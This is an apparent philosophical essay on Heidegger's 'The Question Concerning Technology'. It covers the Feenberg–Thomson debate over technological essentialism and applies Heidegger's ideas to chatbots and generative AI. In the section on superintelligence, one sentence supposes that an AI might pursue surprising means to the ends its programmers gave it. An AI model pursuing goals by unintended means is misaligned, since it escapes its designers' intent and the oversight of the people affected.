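Thomson adds in *Heidegger on Technology's Danger and Promise in the Age of AI* (2025) that the greatest danger is that this could become permanent. People might become so satisfied with optimising themselves that they forget their capacity to disclose the world in other ways, and then forget that they have forgotten. He also thinks genetic engineering might remove that capacity, even by accident.

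Wrathall describes something many people will recognise from their own lives, but his account is further from the lecture, in which Heidegger says little about commitment. Dreyfus and Thomson are closer to it, because both say the harm is the loss of other ways of revealing. Heidegger says that people "could be denied" a more original revealing, which supports Thomson's emphasis on permanence, but the genetic route is Thomson's own addition.

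None of these readings explains why the loss would be so terrible, particularly if nobody felt it. On Plunkett's reconstruction, Heidegger's answer is that human beings are essentially the ones to whom a world is disclosed, and that enframing keeps them from understanding this and living by it. The harm to rivers and forests also matters, but is secondary in this explanation. Plunkett suspects that such claims about the human essence are too ambitious to defend, and that Heidegger's insights might work better as social psychology. If so, the supreme danger becomes one serious danger among others, and not obviously a greater one than the bomb.

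### Where the saving power is supposed to come from

Heidegger turns from the danger to two lines of Hölderlin's hymn "Patmos": "But where danger is, grows / The saving power also." To save a thing, he says, is to fetch it home into its essence. He reasons that if enframing is the extreme danger, and if Hölderlin's words are true, the saving power must grow in the essence of technology itself. A line of poetry cannot guarantee that Hölderlin's words are true, so Heidegger looks for support in the word "essence".

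Up to this point Heidegger has used "essence" to mean what a thing is, as in the example of the tree. He now says that enframing is not the essence of technology in that sense. If enframing were a genus, a steam turbine and a cyclotron would each be an enframing, as an oak is a tree. But when people speak of the essence of a state, they mean the way it holds sway, administers itself, develops and decays. He connects this use of *Wesen* with an old verb that means to last or endure, and he denies that only permanent things, such as Plato's Ideas, endure.

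The new sense of "essence" supports his opening claim that the essence of technology is nothing technological, since a way of holding sway is not a device, but it does not support the further suggestion that nobody can learn this essence from technology. People learn how a state holds sway by studying its courts, taxes and police, and they could presumably learn how technology does by studying power stations and timber companies.

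Heidegger then moves from enduring to granting, citing a novella in which Goethe wrote *fortgewähren*, "to grant permanently", in place of *fortwähren*, "to endure permanently". He concludes that "only what is granted endures". One odd word is not much evidence for this, and it will persuade only those who already think of being as a gift.

A better argument close by does not depend on etymology. Things can show up as stock only if they show up to someone. Enframing therefore needs people as beings to whom things can appear, which no item of stock is. Anyone who notices this has noticed that ordering is only one way of revealing, and that people are more than what they order. Enframing is thus what Heidegger calls "ambiguous" in a lofty sense: it threatens to hide people's part in revealing, but it is also where they can discover that part. Thomson reads Hölderlin's lines as describing this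 danger and promise in a single essence.

The argument shows that people could make such a discovery, but not that they will, or that the river will look different to them if they do.

Heidegger looks to the arts for help, which the Greeks also called *techne*. Art is akin to the essence of technology because both are ways of revealing, but it is fundamentally different because it brings forth, while technology challenges. He believes that in early Greece the arts brought the presence of the gods to radiance, and that nobody then enjoyed them aesthetically or treated them as a sector of culture. Modern art does not necessarily offer the same help, because he thinks "sheer aesthetic-mindedness" now keeps people from art's essence. Ginev suggests Ihde's approach would point to a reformed natural science instead. Heidegger does not consider this in the lecture, although a less domineering science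 would also be akin to enframing and different from it.

Heidegger promises very little. Human activity "can never directly counter this danger", and human achievement alone can never banish it. People can reflect, keep the danger in view and foster the saving power "here and now and in little things", but he does not say which things, and he gives no advice about dams, forests or reactors. He says that even when we see all this, "we are not yet saved", and that "no one can tell" whether art will be granted its highest possibility.

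## How did later philosophers use the lecture, and do its critics succeed?

Feenberg calls the lecture "one of the founding texts of philosophy of technology", although it was not the first. Ernst Kapp, a German geographer and philosopher, had published *Grundlinien einer Philosophie der Technik* ("Elements of a Philosophy of Technology") in 1877. Kapp explained tools as projections of the human body. A hammer, for example, copies the fist and forearm, and a telegraph network resembles the nerves. The lecture is still a founding text in the sense that many later philosophers of technology start from Heidegger, often to disagree with him, whereas few start from Kapp. *Heidegger on Freedom and Technology* (Li and Hu, 2025) places Heidegger at the centre of a decades-long dispute among North American philosophers about whether to study Technology as a whole or particular technologies.

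### From Technology to technologies

Albert Borgmann, a German-born philosopher at the University of Montana, built on Heidegger more than he attacked him. In *Technology and the Character of Contemporary Life* (1984), he compares a hearth with central heating. In a house with a wood-burning stove, one person cut the wood, another lit the fire and the children kept the woodbox full. The family gathered where it was warm. Central heating supplies warmth without work or skill from the family. Borgmann calls this pattern the device paradigm, in which a device makes one commodity, here warmth, easily available and hides the machinery that produces it.

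Borgmann takes from Heidegger the idea that modern technology is a pattern in how people meet things, and extends it from power stations to home life. He thinks people can resist this pattern by protecting what he calls focal practices, such as cooking and eating a meal together, which need skill and attention. Heidegger had told people to foster the saving power in "little things" without naming any, so Borgmann's examples make the advice more specific. His claim is also easier to check than Heidegger's, because anyone can compare how two households spend an evening. The comparison would not always favour a household with a wood fire, because a family that no longer has to carry wood and clear out ash has time for other things.

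Don Ihde moved much further from Heidegger. He gave up asking about Technology in general and described how particular technologies affect experience. A person looks through a pair of glasses and hardly notices them, but has to read a thermometer and work out from the number how cold it is. *Martin Heidegger on Technology* (Turanlı, 2017) reports that Ihde objects to the idea of a single essence on the grounds that "one size does not fit all". According to Li and Hu, he also imitated Heidegger's style to describe a nuclear power plant as a work of art. The parody has a serious point, because Heidegger had written that a Greek temple opens up a world for the people around it, and it is not obvious why a reactor could never do so.

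The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek complains that Heidegger reduces particular technologies to "the sending of being that forms their condition of possibility". He means that Heidegger asks what must already hold for a device to appear at all, but never asks what the device does. Verbeek's best-known example is obstetric ultrasound. A scan shows the foetus as a patient separate from its mother and can reveal defects, so the parents may face a decision they would not otherwise have faced. The scan reveals the foetus in something like Heidegger's sense, but this revealing depends on one machine and how people use it.

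The French philosopher Bernard Stiegler argued in *Technics and Time* (first volume 1994) that people have never existed without technical supports for memory, such as tools and writing, and that their sense of past and future depends on them. If he is right, technology cannot threaten the human essence from outside, because it has been part of that essence from the start.

### Does Heidegger give technology a single essence?

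The fullest dispute about the lecture began with Feenberg's *Questioning Technology* (1999). Feenberg had studied under Herbert Marcuse, who was Heidegger's student until 1932 and later broke with him over Heidegger's support for Hitler. Feenberg charges Heidegger with essentialism, the belief that technology has a single essence, which causes the main problems of modern civilisation. If that were so, better design and democratic control could do little, since every new device would have the same essence.

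Thomson (2000) points out in *From the Question Concerning Technology to the Quest for a Democratic Technology* that Feenberg accepts part of the lecture, crediting Heidegger with showing that technology is not neutral, because it changes the people who use it. Feenberg and Heidegger disagree about whether people can steer it. Feenberg thinks Heidegger overlooks the choices that go into technical design. Thomson gives the example of choosing a speed bump, which forces drivers to slow down, over a speed limit, which appeals to their judgement. One of Feenberg's own cases is Minitel, the French network of home terminals from the 1980s. Its engineers meant it to deliver information such as telephone listings, but users took it up for sending messages to each other, and so changed what kind of technology it was.

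Thomson answered the charge at length in "What's Wrong with Being a Technological Essentialist?" (2000). According to Turanlı, Thomson divides the charge into ahistoricism, substantivism and one-dimensionalism.

The charge of ahistoricism is that Heidegger mistakes a feature of one period for the timeless nature of technology. Thomson replies that for Heidegger an essence belongs to an age. Enframing is how things show up now, and they showed up differently to the Greeks. In his other paper, Thomson adds that Feenberg himself ends by calling for "a historical concept of essence". Thomson's reply succeeds, because Heidegger's contrast between the chalice and the power station would make no sense if he thought technology had always been the same. But Heidegger says little about change within the modern age, when Feenberg's designers work.

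Substantivism is the view that technology carries its own values and transforms society by its own logic, whatever people want. Turanlı presents Thomson as clearing Heidegger of this too, but Thomson concedes that, for Heidegger, nobody can control how technology alters the way reality shows up. He defends Heidegger by arguing that he means a destiny and not a fate, and quotes Hubert Dreyfus's remark that "we are not stuck with it". Turanlı goes further, arguing that only human beings can grant anything, that challenging-forth is an act of human will, and that human will can therefore transform it. This would make Heidegger agree with Feenberg. In the lecture, however, people receive what is granted and do not grant it, and Heidegger says that human activity can never directly counter the danger.

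One-dimensionalism is the claim that all devices reveal the same essence, so people must either accept all of them or reject all of them. Thomson answers that a motorway, a power plant and a mobile phone do not share an essence the way oaks and birches share the essence of a tree. He also points out that Heidegger describes a modern motorway bridge with approval in another text. Feenberg replies that one example does not prove a rule, and Thomson responds that one example is enough.

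Each is right about a different claim. The bridge example shows that Heidegger did not condemn every modern structure, but it does not show that he had any way to tell good ones from bad. Suppose one company builds a dam without consulting anyone, and another redesigns its dam with the fishermen and villagers downstream. Both dams make the river a supplier of power, so both fit Heidegger's description, even though the difference between them matters a great deal to the villagers.

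Feenberg was not persuaded. His first reply, *Constructivism and technology critique* (2000), maintains that Heidegger's work "is clouded by nostalgia", despite what his followers say, and offers only a fragmentary start on describing everyday technical practice. Feenberg combines this start with the French scholar Michel de Certeau's distinction between the strategies of those who run technical systems and the tactics of the subordinates who use them. In a second reply the same year, he wrote that he could appreciate the complexity of Heidegger's position but could not absolve him of "his reactionary attitude toward modernity". That objection concerns Heidegger's outlook and does not show that his account of technology is wrong. Li and Hu reasonably observe that by this point the dispute had largely become one for or against modernity.

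The second reply also contains a better argument. Philosophers in this tradition call particular things and dealings "ontic", and the way things show up as what they are "ontological". Dreyfus treats the ontological as the background that lets particular things appear. Feenberg answers that "the ontic strikes back at the ontological", meaning that what people build and do also changes how things show up. Minitel and the ultrasound scan both seem to be examples. Heidegger's defenders can say that such changes are too small to count as a new understanding of being, but they then need to say how large a change would have to be, which Heidegger doesn't specify.

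Feenberg instead finds in all technical work the features that Heidegger divides between craft and modern technology. He argues that every maker tears materials out of their setting and reduces them to something usable, but also fits the result to the ethical and aesthetic standards of a society. A timber company fells trees by the thousand, but the houses built from them still have to suit the people who live there. On this account, the age of craft and the modern age differ in emphasis. Feenberg thinks only such a theory can explain how a more self-conscious relation to technology might improve technology itself as well as people's attitude to it.

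### Is Heidegger a fatalist?

Dana Belu and Feenberg pressed the charge of fatalism in "Heidegger's Aporetic Ontology of Technology" (2010). They point out that Heidegger sometimes describes enframing as total and sometimes as partial. If it is total, nobody can get enough distance from it to recognise it, let alone escape it, and it is hard to see how Heidegger could have written the lecture. If it is partial, people already have other ways of dealing with things, and enframing seems to be one powerful tendency of the age rather than its essence.

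Heidegger's defenders answer that people can change their practices although no one can choose a new age, just as a congregation can keep up its worship without being able to bring back an age of faith. Thomson gives the example of the Amish, who live with a new device, sometimes for years, before deciding whether it will build solidarity or divide them. Some communities have accepted electric barbecues but not cars, and some members leave their mobile phones in the outhouse overnight so that calls do not interrupt family life. Thomson thinks they may have achieved Heidegger's free relation to technology. In a later text, Heidegger called this attitude *Gelassenheit*, or releasement, which means using technical devices in daily life while remaining able to let go of them at any time.

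The Amish example shows that Heidegger's ideas need not lead to passivity. It also supports Feenberg's case, because the Amish decide together which technologies to admit and on what terms. Their standard, whether a device holds the community together, comes from their own religious life and not from an insight into enframing. Thomson himself grants that Heidegger left no room for making technology more democratic, and attributes this to Heidegger's "excessively dim view of democracy".

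Critics are therefore wrong to charge Heidegger with strict fatalism or ahistoricism. He says that things become standing-reserve "more or less distinctly", which fits a reading of enframing as partial and leaves people room to act. But this reading weakens his claim to have found what governs the whole age. Feenberg's practical objection also stands, because the lecture does not help anyone choose between two designs or decide who should have a say in them.

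### Can a free relationship reconcile the two camps?

Li and Hu think Heidegger's defenders and critics such as Ihde and Feenberg share more than they realise. The defenders usually argue that studies of particular devices miss the ontological level, but Li and Hu observe that this argument has produced little agreement. They propose starting instead from the aim Heidegger announces at the beginning of the lecture, a free relationship to technology, because philosophers who study particular technologies want that too.

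Li and Hu's key term is "horizon", the background understanding a person needs before anything can make sense. They imagine a student in a library who uses AI to outline a course paper. While all goes well, he focuses on the text on the screen and hardly notices the computer, the Wi-Fi or the library. If the program stops loading, he notices the keyboard and the connection. If he then learns that he has a terminal illness, the paper may stop mattering to him at all. Li and Hu conclude that no horizon is final, that different ages have had different ones, and that people are therefore always free to choose another.

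The last step does not follow. The student chooses neither the failed connection nor the diagnosis, so the examples show that a horizon can change, but not that anyone can change it at will. The change in the connection example is also too small, since a student who turns from writing to fixing the Wi-Fi still sees everything around him as a means to finishing the paper. Li and Hu themselves quote Heidegger's statement that unconcealment "is never a human handiwork", which is hard to reconcile with choosing one's horizon.

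A more limited agreement seems possible. Li and Hu quote Robert Scharff, one of Heidegger's defenders, who says that people can love their information technologies and analyse them as concretely as they like, as long as they remember that they do so in an atmosphere that encourages them to define knowledge as information processing. Ihde and Thomson could probably both accept that, but Feenberg would also want to change the technologies.

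### From the atomic bomb to language models

Heidegger's best-known influence on AI came through *Being and Time*. Dreyfus used its account of skilled activity to criticize early AI researchers, who assumed that people follow mental rules and tried to program computers with them. In his 2025 book, Thomson instead applies Heidegger's later philosophy of technology to atomic weapons, gene editing and generative AI in turn.

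Thomson finds a similar pattern with nuclear weapons, gene editing and artificial intelligence. After Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the international community came to accept that nobody should use nuclear weapons again, but governments went on developing them. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos. Nineteen countries imposed a moratorium on all editing of embryos, while eleven others, including the United States, Britain and China, still allowed it for non-reproductive purposes. In March 2023 nearly 35,000 people signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause for six months, but the laboratories carried on. Thomson thinks the rush to regain control comes from the same understanding of being as the technologies. He still thinks people should keep trying to regain control, treating the symptoms as well as the cause,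 and he admits that Heidegger neglected the symptoms.

Thomson argues that AI now extends the drive to get the most for the least to writing and thinking. A student who regards education as a way to get the best-paid job for the least work has good reason to let a chatbot write the essay. Thomson fears that people will get used to work that is perhaps 70 percent as good as that of the best writers, because it is instant and made to order. He recalls Dreyfus's warning that we will become like computers more than they will become like us.

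Giorgi Vachnadze, in a review of Thomson's book, applies the lecture's vocabulary more directly and writes that ChatGPT turns thinking itself into a standing reserve. The description fits quite well, since developers collect what people have written, extract patterns from it and store these in a model that supplies text on demand. But a public library also stores writing for use on demand, and few people would call it a danger to the human essence. Vachnadze's claim therefore needs a further distinction, perhaps that a chatbot's users, unlike a library's readers, get text without encountering an author.

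According to Thomson, AI is still an expression of enframing, not its cause, because enframing is older than computers. He says people are still the ones to whom a world is disclosed, while a language model has no world of its own and nothing matters to it. He therefore expects neither salvation nor extinction from superintelligent machines, which he calls "nowhere in the offing".

Some of Thomson's argument has dated quickly. He tested ChatGPT-4 and found its jokes painful and its answers on philosophy often superficial or false. He expected such systems to stay far below the most skilful human writers for the foreseeable future. But he tested only one early model, and developers have since released much stronger ones, so his tests are poor evidence of what AI can do now. If a later system writes as well as the best people, the figure of 70 percent no longer applies to it. Thomson's confidence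 about superintelligence also looks less justified. He grants that an AI might find surprising means to the ends its programmers gave it, and it could do that without caring about anything.

His claim that a language model has no world is different, since no test of its jokes or essays will settle it. The claim also matters little to his worry about human beings, which he can restate without assuming that AI is worse at anything. He argues that people grow by caring about something, trying it and failing. Someone who orders stories to suit their existing tastes never discovers what else there is to like. This worry is close to Heidegger's remark that people in the technological age seem to meet only themselves, and it would apply even if the stories were excellent.

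People can have a free relation to AI without giving it up. Thomson wants them to treat things as richer in meaning than anyone can ever fully capture, and to use technology to bring out some of that meaning, as they already do with microscopes, synthesisers and word processors. He counts using ChatGPT to examine the ambitions of the people who build such systems as one such use. He thinks cheating in schools is "nipped in the bud" once students learn that education is for developing their own abilities. That seems too hopeful, since even students who love a subject still need grades.

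One of Thomson's own examples shows what his account leaves out. A company used an AI program to screen job applications, and the program added points for mentioning baseball and subtracted points for mentioning softball. It had learned sexual discrimination from the company's past records. A freer attitude to technology does not help a woman whose application the program has rejected. Somebody has to change the program or stop using it, so Feenberg's question of who decides still needs an answer.

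Vachnadze reviews the book favourably and raises no direct objection to it, but his view differs from Thomson's on one point. He calls the drive to optimise "Neoliberal through and through", while Thomson regards the capitalist economy as an expression of the technological understanding of being. This difference matters in practice because, if economic arrangements produce the drive, labour law, public ownership or different rules for schools could weaken it directly. If Thomson is right, such reforms would not change its source, and he would need to explain why people who live under different economic rules should feel the drive just as strongly.
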